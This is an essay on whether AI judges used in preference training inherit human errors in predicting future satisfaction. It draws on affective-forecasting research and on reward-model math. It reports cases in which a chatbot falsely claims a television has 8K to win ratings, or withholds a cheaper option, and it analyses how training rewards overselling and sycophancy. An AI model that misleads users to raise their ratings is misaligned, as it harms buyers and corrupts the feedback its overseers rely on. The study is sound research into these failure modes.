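# Whether language model judges inherit human errors about future preferences

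## How AI judges are used, and what it would mean for them to inherit a human error

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores AI answers or picks the better of two. Companies and researchers use LLM judges to compare and train AI systems, work that people used to do and still do in part. Much AI advice turns out to be good or bad only after someone acts on it, so rating it requires a prediction, and people often mispredict what will satisfy them. Psychologists have named several of these errors, including impact bias and projection bias. A judge that learned from human writing and ratings might make the same errors, larger ones, or different ones.

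A television purchase in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows where the guess comes in. A shop's chatbot, a small Llama-2-7B model, talks to a customer played by another language model. The customer must have 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and wants the cheapest set that offers it. Only the chatbot has the details of the three sets on sale. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. The chatbot recommends B, claiming without evidence that it has 8K, and the customer chooses it.

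Suppose a real buyer is in that position. At the end of the chat, before she orders, the shop asks her to rate the advice from 1 to 5. She gives it a 5, her *immediate rating*. She expects to be just as glad of the advice in a month, so her *predicted satisfaction* is also 5. Somebody else, or an LLM judge, could make this prediction for her. The set arrives, the picture is only 4K, and she regrets the purchase. When the shop asks again after a month, she gives the advice a 2, her *later rating*. Her *forecasting error* is her predicted satisfaction minus her later rating, or 5 − 2 = +3.

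The immediate rating and the prediction agree here, but they can differ. A buyer might give the chat top marks for speed and good manners while doubting that she will like the television. The rating form that Liang and colleagues use reserves its top score for a chatbot that gave "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", and it does not cover the buyer's later experience with the product. Still, a buyer can hardly call advice helpful without some idea of how the purchase will turn out. An immediate rating therefore usually includes a forecast mixed with other judgments, and a researcher who has only that rating cannot separate them.

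"Later" is also imprecise. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a student, Alice, who asks a chatbot for affordable places to travel, rates the conversation, and books a trip. The booking email triggers a request to rate the same conversation again. By then Alice has acted on the advice but has not yet taken the trip, and a third rating after her return could differ again. The paper's software records both ratings without marking either as correct. That seems right, since a buyer whose television breaks may give good advice a low rating. The later rating is the standard for measuring forecasting errors because it draws on what happened, but it may still be wrong about the advice.

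### How a verdict becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Suppose the shop trains its chatbot this way, and the chatbot writes two answers to one customer's question. Answer 1 states that B has 8K and is the cheapest. Answer 2 states that C is the cheapest set with confirmed 8K. A rater who cannot see the product details reads both and picks answer 1, according to which the customer would get the same picture for $428 less.

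That choice is now a piece of data: a question, a winning answer and a losing one. The developer collects a great many of these and uses them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The usual assumption, which Liang and colleagues share, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

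P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of zero between two answers' scores means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Because the reward model is fitted only to those choices, if raters keep choosing answers that promise the wanted feature at a low price, it will score such answers highly whether or not the promise is true.

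To update the chatbot, the developer then has it write new answers, which the reward model scores. A training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the winning and losing answers. Both methods use judgments made before the television arrives, though a few experiments have tried training on later outcomes instead.

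Because the formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, a forecasting error matters only when it is larger for one answer than for the other. If a rater overestimates the buyer's satisfaction by one point for every television, the extra point cancels and does no harm. Overrating 8K, for example, distorts the comparison between an answer that recommends an 8K set and one that recommends saving the money, but has little effect on a comparison of two 8K sets.

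### Where an LLM judge takes the person's place

AI feedback uses the same process, except that an LLM judge, rather than a person, picks the better of two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer 1 with the probability that an AI evaluator does. This leaves open how well the second probability matches the first and how any bias in it affects the model being trained. Liang and colleagues built their training data this way. They had Llama-3.1-70B play a customer, showed it conversations with two shops' chatbots, and asked, "Which store's service do you find more satisfactory?"

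At least one leading company, Anthropic, uses AI feedback to train its models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the model's training techniques. A month earlier, in a post on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic wrote that Claude itself produces "rankings of possible responses" that can be used to train later versions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still describes paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection". A model trained this way may inherit human judgments both directly from the workers and indirectly from an earlier model's rankings, which will make it hard to tell where any particular error came from.

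In other set-ups the judge's score is itself the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks with no checkable answer, which include most personal advice. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and the reward is the probability-weighted average, so a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives 4.4. The model under training writes eight answers at each step, and the algorithm favours those that score above the rest of the batch. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek also uses its V4 model as its own judge while training it on tasks that are hard to verify.

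A growing number of methods give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question, instead of asking it about satisfaction. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write long research reports, a judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B score one criterion at a time from 0 to 4 and instructs it to judge only how well the answer satisfies that criterion. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases, which is plausible. But the rubric can still contain a forecast, because a person or model has to choose the criteria. For example, the criterion "recommends a set with 8K" assumes that 8K will matter to the buyer after the purchase.

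Judges are also used outside training. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluation, training, and picking the best of several draft answers before the user sees one. Public tests such as MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto are a form of evaluation in which a judge compares answers from different AI systems to rank the systems. Those answers often differ a good deal in quality. In training, the judge usually has to tell apart several answers from the same model, which can be very close to each other.

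The harm from a forecasting error depends on how the judge is used. In a public test, the error ranks the wrong system first, which misleads readers and perhaps the developer but doesn't directly change any model. When a judge chooses among drafts, the error sends one user the worse answer. In training, it becomes part of what the model learns to aim for. A finding about judges in one of these uses may not apply to another, because the answers they compare are so different.

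### Wrong about the facts, wrong about the feelings

The buyer of option B was wrong about a fact, because she believed the set had 8K when it did not. If she instead buys option C, which has 8K as the chatbot stated, she may find a month later that she mostly watches the news and cannot tell the picture from that of her old set. Everything she believed about the television was true, but she made an error about her feelings given the facts, because she expected 8K to matter more to her than it did.

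The same purchase can involve both an error about the facts and an error about her feelings. We can separate them by asking what she would have predicted if she had known the facts. For option B, she predicted a 5 and later reported a 2. Suppose that, told in advance the picture was only 4K, she would have predicted a 1. Her error about the facts is then 5 − 1 = +4. Her error about her feelings is 1 − 2 = −1, since she minds the missing feature a little less than she would have expected. Together they make up the total error of +3. Because the two errors can have opposite signs, as they do here, the total can be small even when both are large.

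The two errors also have different remedies. An honest chatbot or a product sheet corrects the mistake about resolution, but neither helps a buyer who knows all about the set and misjudges how much she will care.

Liang and colleagues study mistakes about the facts, and their method of scoring a purchase makes this plain. Buying nothing scores 0. Buying a set that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying one that has it scores the lowest price at which the feature was available divided by the price paid, so option C scores 1 and option A, at $1,860, scores about 0.77. An 8K set can never disappoint in this scheme by being 8K and not mattering. The same goes for their formal definition of what a person expects at the end of a conversation, which they call foresight value:

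foresight value = the average of EU(s; θ) over the states s that the person believes possible

Here s is a possible state of the world, θ stands for the person's preferences, and EU(s; θ) is the utility she can expect if s is the true state. She can have false beliefs about s, and a chatbot can cause them, but the formula always uses her true preferences θ. To represent an error about her future feelings, it would need a second, mistaken θ for the preferences she thinks she will have. So this kind of experiment provides evidence about judges that believe false claims, but little about judges that overrate what people will enjoy.

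### Inherited, amplified and inverted errors

Suppose many buyers predict their satisfaction and later report it, and on average they predict 0.8 points too high. An LLM judge reads the buyers' conversations and predicts their satisfaction too. If its predictions are also about 0.8 too high, and this comes from the human data that shaped it, the judge has *inherited* the error. If they are 1.5 too high, it has *amplified* the error, and if they are 0.5 too low, it has *inverted* the error. The judge's average error could also be near zero, in which case it doesn't have the problem. These terms describe only the judge's own predictions, but even a small error in them could in principle have large effects on a model trained on them.

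The errors discussed here have a consistent direction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of AI feedback as the reverse. Forecasting errors don't fit that contrast well. If most people overrate the same feature, their verdicts are biased too, and adding more raters does not average the mistake away. A judge that reproduced those verdicts perfectly would inherit the bias and still score very well on any test of agreement with human raters.

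However, a matching number does not establish where the error came from. In the television case, both the buyer and the judge read the chatbot's claim that option B has 8K, and neither can see the product details. Liang and colleagues give their judge the customer's requirement, the prices and the two conversations, but not the table of features. Their definition of foresight value applies equally to the user and to a separate evaluator, because both form their beliefs from the same conversation. A judge trained without any human ratings could therefore believe the false claim, just as the buyer did. The two would share an error without either having copied it, and seeing the product details might correct both.

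Copying is a better explanation when the judge has all the relevant facts and still errs as people do. If it knows that the set has 8K and how the buyer watches television, but still overestimates how much she will enjoy the sharper picture, missing product information can't explain the mistake. An evaluator would still have to rule out that the judge erred only because it knows little about this particular buyer, since the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different users, as Liang and colleagues note.

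Most judges never state a forecast. They return a score or the letter of the better answer, and a researcher has to infer the implied forecast from that. Evidence that a language model gives humanlike wrong answers to a psychologist's questionnaire therefore doesn't show that the same model errs when it judges AI advice. Studies need to test whether LLM judges, given the same information as users and measured against those users' later ratings, err in the same direction as the users and by a similar amount, and whether that error comes from human data.

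## What people get wrong when they predict their own satisfaction

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, point out that people can generally tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Most of the experiments asked people about their happiness in general, whereas people rating AI advice are asked about the advice. That difference affects how much of the research applies to such ratings.

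### Impact bias

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) tested people's forecasts of their happiness after a tenure decision, when an assistant professor either gets a permanent post or usually loses the job. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors who had not yet faced the decision predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or being denied tenure. Another 67 people, whose decisions had been made up to ten years earlier, reported their current happiness.

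| | Predicted | Reported | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, got tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | +0.66 |
| Years 1–5, did not | 3.42 | 4.71 | −1.29 |
| Years 6–10, got tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 | −0.17 |
| Years 6–10, did not | 4.97 | 5.23 | −0.26 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points in the first five years. Among people who had been through a tenure decision, the difference was 0.53, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The predictions for years six to ten were about right.

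People overestimate how satisfied they will be in the early years after a good outcome and underestimate it after a bad one. This impact bias differs from optimism because it exaggerates the difference between good and bad outcomes. A rater who did the same with two AI answers would exaggerate the gap between them, and a reward model learns from that gap.

Only seven people in the table had been denied tenure within the past five years, so the 4.71 is unreliable. The predictions and reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues note that the assistant professors who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest and got it, which would leave the denied group mostly made up of people who never minded much.

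Their election study avoids this problem by following the same people. In 1994 an experimenter stopped 57 voters outside a polling station in Texas and asked how happy they would be a month after each candidate for governor won. The researchers later reached 25 of them by telephone. Supporters of the loser, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33, a little above the 5.00 they had given on election day. Supporters of the winner, George Bush, had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, but there were only ten of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

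Across these two studies and a third on romantic break-ups, Gilbert and colleagues calculated an average effect size (a correlation, r) of .38 to .41 for bad events and .02 to .12 for good ones. On this evidence, people considerably overestimate how unhappy bad events will make them but barely overestimate how happy good events will make them.

Later studies did find the error for good events. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) used a university housing lottery that assigned students to better and worse residences at random, so the luckier students should have been no different from the rest beforehand. Students predicted how happy they would be overall, again from 1 to 7, after a year in each kind of residence. They expected a large difference, according to Wilson and Gilbert's summary, but a year later students in the better and worse residences were almost equally happy.

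People can correctly predict that a change will improve their lives but overestimate how much. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years' time with their actual satisfaction. Buyers were more satisfied after the move, but in the long run the gain was smaller than they had expected. The published version, which Neuroscience News summarises, covers more than 800 buyers in Germany and limits the finding to those who moved mainly because they were buying. The Happier Lives Institute's review of this research, *Affective forecasting* (2022), reports that kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 after a year, but it rose by 15.

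### Focalism and the neglect of coping

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of the error, and Wilson and Gilbert's later account relies mainly on two. One is focalism, the habit of thinking about a single event and forgetting what else will be going on. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman in which Californians and Midwesterners reported nearly the same life satisfaction, yet people in both regions predicted that Californians would score about 0.6 points higher on an 11-point scale. Californians did like their weather more, but it mattered less to their lives than people assumed when a researcher asked about it. The television buyer makes the same mistake if she pictures herself admiring the screen and forgets that on most evenings she will be half-watching the news while she cooks.

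Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans predicted milder reactions to a win or a loss after thinking carefully about what else would demand their attention. This kind of exercise does not always help. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) cites medical research showing that healthy people tend to underestimate patients' quality of life. Exercises meant to widen their focus beyond the illness pushed the estimates even lower. Getting them to think about how people adapt worked better, so focalism can't be the whole explanation.

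The other cause is that people fail to foresee how well they will cope with a disappointment. Gilbert and colleagues call this immune neglect, after a "psychological immune system" of excuses and reinterpretations that work best when the person doesn't notice them. In one of their experiments, people rejected for a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had made the decision than if a team had, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. People who only predicted their reactions did not anticipate this difference.

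The election study gives some evidence of the same process. Before the vote, Richards's supporters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a potential governor and expected their opinion to stay the same if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60. This kind of coping applies to bad events, which would explain why the early studies found a larger error for those events. Gilbert and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the losses they studied were bigger events than the gains. A user who follows poor advice may also come to accept the result, in which case her later rating will be higher than she would have predicted at the time.

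### The dispute over wording

In one election study, voters predicted how happy they would be after a particular event, but a month later a caller asked them how happy they were in general. Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer (2012) argued that this kind of mismatch produces part of the apparent bias. They had people predict and later report both their feelings about an event, either an election result or an exam grade, and their feelings in general. People predicted their feelings about the event accurately and overestimated only on the general question. Most had taken the general question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the event.

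Gilbert and colleagues had answered a version of this objection in 1998. In their view, a voter who doesn't realise she will have stopped thinking about the election is making a real mistake, called focalism, rather than one created by the questionnaire. They also ran laboratory experiments, including the one with the job interviewers, that measured feelings within minutes of the bad news, when participants were unlikely to have forgotten it.

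Wilson and Gilbert replied to the criticism in 2013 in *The impact bias is alive and well*, arguing that Levine and her co-authors had overlooked a good deal of contrary evidence. They also argued that people overestimate the intensity of their feelings even when both the prediction and the later report concern the same event.

*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people predict the intensity of an emotion, how often they will feel it, and how it will affect their general mood. It followed 643 students getting a midterm grade and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or the effect on mood, and their overestimate for mood grew over time. In further experiments, errors about intensity came from changes in how important the event seemed, and errors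 about frequency came from changes in how often people thought about it.

Both sides look partly right. People overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but they are better at predicting how they will feel at moments when they are thinking about the event. Rating AI advice later makes them think about it. If the shop asks the buyer after a month how satisfied she is with its advice about the television, she has to think about the television. Her forecasting error may therefore be smaller than the tenure and housing results suggest, since those came from questions about general happiness.

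### Projection bias

Projection bias is easier to state exactly. Loewenstein and colleagues start from the observation that tastes depend on a person's state, which can mean hunger, mood, habit or anything else that alters what she enjoys. People understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so their predictions end up between their present tastes and their future ones:

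predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

Utility here means how much she gets out of something. The number a ranges from 0, where she predicts correctly, to 1, where she expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are today. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that using the same a for every state is too simple, since someone might predict her thirst well but an addiction badly.

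Their clearest evidence is a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*. The researchers offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive in a week's time. The choice was between fruit and less healthy things such as chocolate bars and crisps. Half the participants chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, and half just after lunch. Within each half, some knew that the snack would come in the late afternoon and the others that it would come after lunch, which made four groups of 50. Loewenstein and colleagues give the share in each group that chose an unhealthy snack:

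| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, as the difference between the columns shows. But their present hunger also affected the choice, although it would be gone by the time the snack arrived. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the 78% and the 26% as true preferences, because those groups chose in the same state in which they would eat. On that reading, the share of hungry people choosing chocolate for after lunch should have fallen from 78% to 26%, but it fell only to 42%. It was 16 points short of the full 52-point change, which corresponds to an a of about 0.3. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for people choosing after lunch for a hungry afternoon. These figures are rough, because the percentage of people choosing chocolate doesn't measure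 utility.

The experiment also recorded choices, not satisfaction. When the snacks arrived, participants could change their minds, and far more of them took the unhealthy option than had chosen it in advance. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this because they expected immediate pleasure to sway the choice. So even a choice made at the moment of eating may not show which snack a person will be glad that evening to have eaten.

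People make a similar error about each other. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each group knew that the other valued the mug differently but adjusted only about halfway, despite a reward for accurate guesses. This matters for AI training because many people who rate AI answers are judging on somebody else's behalf.

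Loewenstein and colleagues also apply the formula to things that last, such as a tent. Suppose the television buyer is in the shop on the eve of a World Cup, when an evening in front of a sharp picture is worth $2.00 to her. Over the life of the set the average will be $0.80. With an a of 0.3, she predicts

(1 − 0.3) × $0.80 + 0.3 × $2.00 = $1.16 an evening

If the set lasts 1,500 evenings, she expects $1,740 of enjoyment from option C, which costs $1,438, so she thinks she will come out $302 ahead. She actually gets $1,200 of enjoyment and ends up $238 behind. On a dull day she could make the opposite mistake and pass up a set worth buying. But that mistake is easier to correct, because she can go back to the shop another day, and returning a television is harder than buying one. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods.

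Projection bias and impact bias can cause opposite errors. Wilson and Gilbert mention shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Both terms can also describe the same mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues count the tenure results as evidence of projection bias because they think the assistant professors did not foresee how much they would adapt. A judge that overestimated the lasting pleasure of a purchase would fit either description. To tell the two biases apart, a researcher would have to vary the user's state at the time of the prediction and see whether the judge's forecast changed with it.

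### Comparing options side by side

People often predict and choose with the options side by side (joint evaluation), then live with only one of them (separate evaluation). *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that this change causes a distinct forecasting error. A buyer comparing two televisions in a shop can easily see which has the sharper picture, but she may find the difference hard to notice at home, where she has only one.

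People who compare two options side by side can overestimate how much a difference in amount will affect their happiness. For example, people who compare selling 160 copies of a book with selling 240 predict that they would be clearly happier with 240. But an author who sees only the 160 can't easily tell whether it is a good number, so she is likely to feel much as she would have felt about 240. Selling no copies is different, because an author knows that is bad without a comparison.

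*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments. In the book experiment, people who saw the scenarios together again predicted larger differences in happiness between 80 and 160 copies, and between 160 and 240, than people who saw one scenario each. But FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome of the repeat as mixed. The book scenarios are also hypothetical, so the experiment compares predictions with other predictions and doesn't show how an author with 160 real readers would feel.

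Something similar seems to happen when the outcome is real, as in Harvard's housing lottery. The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported that first-year students named social life, community and relationships with roommates when asked what would matter most to their happiness in a house. Just before getting their assignments, they put much more weight on the buildings. The buildings varied a lot between houses and social life varied less, so a student comparing houses had more to say about the buildings.

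### The end-of-history illusion

People also underestimate how much they will change over a decade. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers could compare, for instance, the change 30-year-olds predicted with the change 40-year-olds reported. At every age, people reported a good deal of past change and expected little more. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

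The illusion also appeared in what people would pay for concerts. On average, they would pay about $129 to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years, but only about $80 to see a performance now by the musician they had liked best ten years earlier.

If people exaggerate how much they have changed, this design will make them appear to underestimate how much they will change. "The End of History Illusion" (Quoidbach et al., 2013) checked its personality results against a survey that had tested the same adults twice, roughly ten years apart, which makes faulty memory unlikely to be the whole explanation. Harris and Busseri (2019) questioned whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction, and Quoidbach and his colleagues defended it in a comment the following year.

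### Which errors could affect a rating of an AI answer

None of these experiments asked anyone to rate advice, so applying them to AI answers is a matter of inference.

A great deal of evidence supports impact bias, including studies that followed the same people over time and one that used random assignment. Most of the firm results concern happiness in general, though, and the error should be smaller when people predict their satisfaction with the advice itself. The early studies found the bias mainly for bad events, so it is most likely to appear in ratings of answers that recommend something with a painful downside, such as leaving a secure job or having a difficult conversation with a parent. A rater who overestimates how long a failure would hurt will score these answers too low.

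Projection bias is also well supported, and it carries over to ratings more easily because it can occur whenever the rater's state differs from the user's state when she acts. Someone who asks for a fitness plan on New Year's Day rates it while she feels determined, then has to follow it on dark mornings in February. Paid raters face a similar problem when they judge advice for people who are frightened or short of money, if the raters are neither. The mug experiment suggests that they will adjust for the difference, but not enough.

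There is less evidence on side-by-side comparison, but the experiments closely resemble how developers collect preference data. A rater sees two answers together, while the user gets only one. Suppose one answer suggests eight places to visit on a trip and the other suggests twelve. The longer list may well win the comparison, but a traveller who sees only the eight will not miss the other four. If an answer recommends a museum on a day it is closed, she will notice without comparing it to another answer. Joint evaluation should therefore lead raters to overweight differences of degree, such as length or the number of options, and distort their judgment of differences of kind less. An immediate rating of a single conversation avoids this particular problem.

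The end-of-history illusion probably matters least for ordinary questions, because a buyer's taste in televisions will hardly change in a month. It could matter for advice about a career or where to live, but a researcher would have to wait years to collect the ratings that could reveal it.

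## Theory: how an error could pass into a judge and grow under training

An LLM judge could pick up a human forecasting error from its training text, from people's preference judgments, or from its scoring instructions. Whether the error then harms a model in training depends on how the error varies across answers.

### Routes into the judge

A language model first learns to predict text, and a lot of text contains people's predictions about how they will feel. People write that losing their job would destroy them, or that a new kitchen will change their lives. Fewer write a year later that they hardly notice the kitchen. A model that learns from such text may come to predict what people expect to feel rather than what they end up feeling. But the text also includes reviews written after six months of use and psychology papers on impact bias, which give the model some information it could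 use to correct the mistake. It's unclear from theory alone which influence would be stronger when the model judges an answer.

Preference verdicts could add another error, because raters usually choose between two answers before anyone has acted on either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when a bias in such choices passes into a reward model. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but much of its algebra applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. One such trait is overselling, which means promising the buyer more than she will get. For each pair of an answer that oversells and one that doesn't, the probability that raters pick the overselling answer can be converted to log-odds. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the reward model will score overselling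 answers higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

Overselling answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine out of ten overselling answers exaggerate mildly, and raters prefer each of them to a sober answer 60% of the time. The tenth is a blatant lie that raters prefer 1% of the time. Overselling answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, because the lie's very low log-odds outweigh the slightly positive log-odds of the other nine.

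*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about biases that come from a rater's current state. Projection bias would be one of these, since the reward model has no information showing that a rater's mood will pass.

A judge with no false beliefs can still make an error because of its instructions. If a developer asks which answer a user would prefer, the correct reply is the one she prefers now, including any mistake she is making about the future. Liang and colleagues asked in their experiment which shop's service was more satisfactory. A judge that knew the customer would regret her purchase could still pick the overselling shop and answer that question correctly. The developer might fix this by changing the question, but not by giving the judge better knowledge.

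The instructions are the easiest source of error to check. An evaluator can give the same judge the same answers twice, asking first which one the user prefers now and then which one the user will rate higher in a month. If the error disappears with the second wording, the instructions caused it.

If the error remains, an evaluator can test a copy of the model from before any preference training. If that copy also makes the error, the error probably came from text. But such early copies often answer questions badly, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A cleaner experiment would start two copies from the same point and train one on verdicts that users gave right after a conversation, and the other on verdicts that the same users gave after acting on the advice. If the copy trained on early verdicts makes the human error and the other doesn't, the timing of the verdicts is responsible.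 More than one route could contribute, so the evaluator should expect some of these changes to reduce the error without eliminating it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain why verdicts given too early can be worse than merely inaccurate. They compare foresight value with a second measure, hindsight value. Let m be the buyer's state of mind when the conversation ends and w the information available to a simulator, a model that predicts what will happen next. For possible states of the world s and the buyer's preferences θ:

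foresight value = the average of EU(s, m; θ) over states s, weighted by the buyer's beliefs given m

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, m; θ) over states s, weighted by the simulator's beliefs given w

EU, her expected utility in state s, depends on her state of mind, m, because m determines what she does next, such as which set she orders. The foresight value also depends on m through her beliefs about which states are likely. An answer can therefore raise the foresight value by changing those beliefs, without improving what happens to her.

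Suppose that one in five televisions without a listed resolution, such as option B, has 8K. Under the scoring rule in Liang and colleagues' experiments, buying B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot claims that it does, and the buyer becomes 90% sure, so her foresight value for buying B is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator that uses the one-in-five rate gives the purchase a hindsight value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Had the chatbot admitted that the resolution was unknown, her foresight value for B would also have been −0.6, and she would have bought option C, which is worth about 0.94 on average, slightly under 1 because B might have offered 8K for less.

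The argument fails if the simulator treats the conversation as true. It would then also assign a 90% probability to the television having 8K, simulate a buyer happy with her delivery most of the time, and return the same 0.8 as the buyer, so training would reward the false claim as before. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator still has to be given the set the buyer ordered, so the answer can affect the outcome through her actions, but it can't affect the simulator's estimates about the television.

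A simulator that meets this condition can be wrong about televisions without giving the chatbot an incentive to lie to it. Liang and colleagues rely on this point, and in their experiments training on simulated hindsight left buyers better off. But the chatbot can still earn reward from the simulator's mistakes by steering buyers. If the simulator assumed that nearly every unlisted feature was present, training would favour answers that sent buyers to televisions with blank listings.

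The simulator must also reveal enough for feedback to penalize misleading answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wanted to pay as little as possible. After training on hindsight limited to the item purchased, their model told her that only the $950 machine had them, although a $770 machine did too. She got the racks she needed and never learned about the cheaper machine, so her feedback did little to train the model to mention it.

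How long to wait is a separate matter. If the buyer's enjoyment in each period lies between a minimum and a maximum, and each later period counts for γ times the one before, then Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N periods misjudges the difference between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and enjoyment between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for an immediate verdict, 3.1 after ten periods and 0.4 after thirty. The result assumes that the evaluator correctly values what she has seen so far. This may not hold in simulated hindsight, where a language model plays the satisfied or disappointed buyer, because its reaction to the simulated outcome is also a prediction of someone's feelings and may be wrong.

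### When a bias changes which answer wins

For any one answer to a question, we can split the judge's score into three parts:

score = h + b + e

Here h is the user's later satisfaction if she gets this answer, b is the judge's consistent error on this answer, and e is random noise that would differ if the judge scored the answer again. If b is the same for every answer, it doesn't change their ranking.

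A judge that exaggerates every difference by the same factor also leaves rankings unchanged. If it rates a good purchase as twice as far above average as it really is, and a bad one as twice as far below, it still ranks the good one higher. The simplest form of impact bias is therefore harmless here, and even helps a little because larger differences are easier to distinguish from noise.

A judge can rank answers wrongly when b differs between them for reasons other than h. Suppose one answer advises a user to leave her secure job, which gives an even chance of a later satisfaction of 5 or 3, and another advises her to stay, which gives 3.8 for certain. Leaving is better on average, at 4.0. A judge that overestimates the pain of failure and expects 2 instead of 3 will put leaving at 3.5 and prefer the advice to stay.

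To see how much damage such errors do in general, let the judge score n answers to the same question and keep the best one. Assume that h and the score are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that the average h rises or falls in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line is Cov(h, score) / Var(score). The highest of n scores lies on average z standard deviations above the mean, where z depends only on n and is about 1.77 for n = 16. Multiplying the slope by this distance gives

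expected change in h = z × Cov(h, score) / SD(score)

Replacing h with b gives the expected change in the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove a version without the normality assumption for best-of-n selection. In their version, the change in any bounded trait is n times its covariance with U^(n−1), where U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than a given answer. When the variables are normal, their result reduces to the formula above.

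Breeders use a similar formula. In the two-trait breeder's equation in LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, selection on one trait shifts a second trait by the genetic covariance between them times the strength of the selection. Later satisfaction corresponds to the second trait, since the judge can select only on the score.

Consider two cases with 16 answers and noise with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5. In one, h has an SD of 1, b has an SD of 0.5, and they are independent. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so its SD is about 1.22, and Cov(h, score) is just the variance of h, which is 1. In the other, h has an SD of 1, b has an SD of 2, and their correlation is −0.8. Their covariance is −0.8 × 1 × 2 = −1.6. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 + 0.25 − 3.2 = 2.05, its SD is about 1.43, and Cov(h, score) is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Choosing the highest-scoring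 answer changes each part as follows:

| | Later satisfaction h | Bias b | Noise e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, independent bias | +1.44 | +0.36 | +0.36 | +2.16 |
| Large bias, correlation −0.8 | −0.74 | +2.96 | +0.31 | +2.53 |

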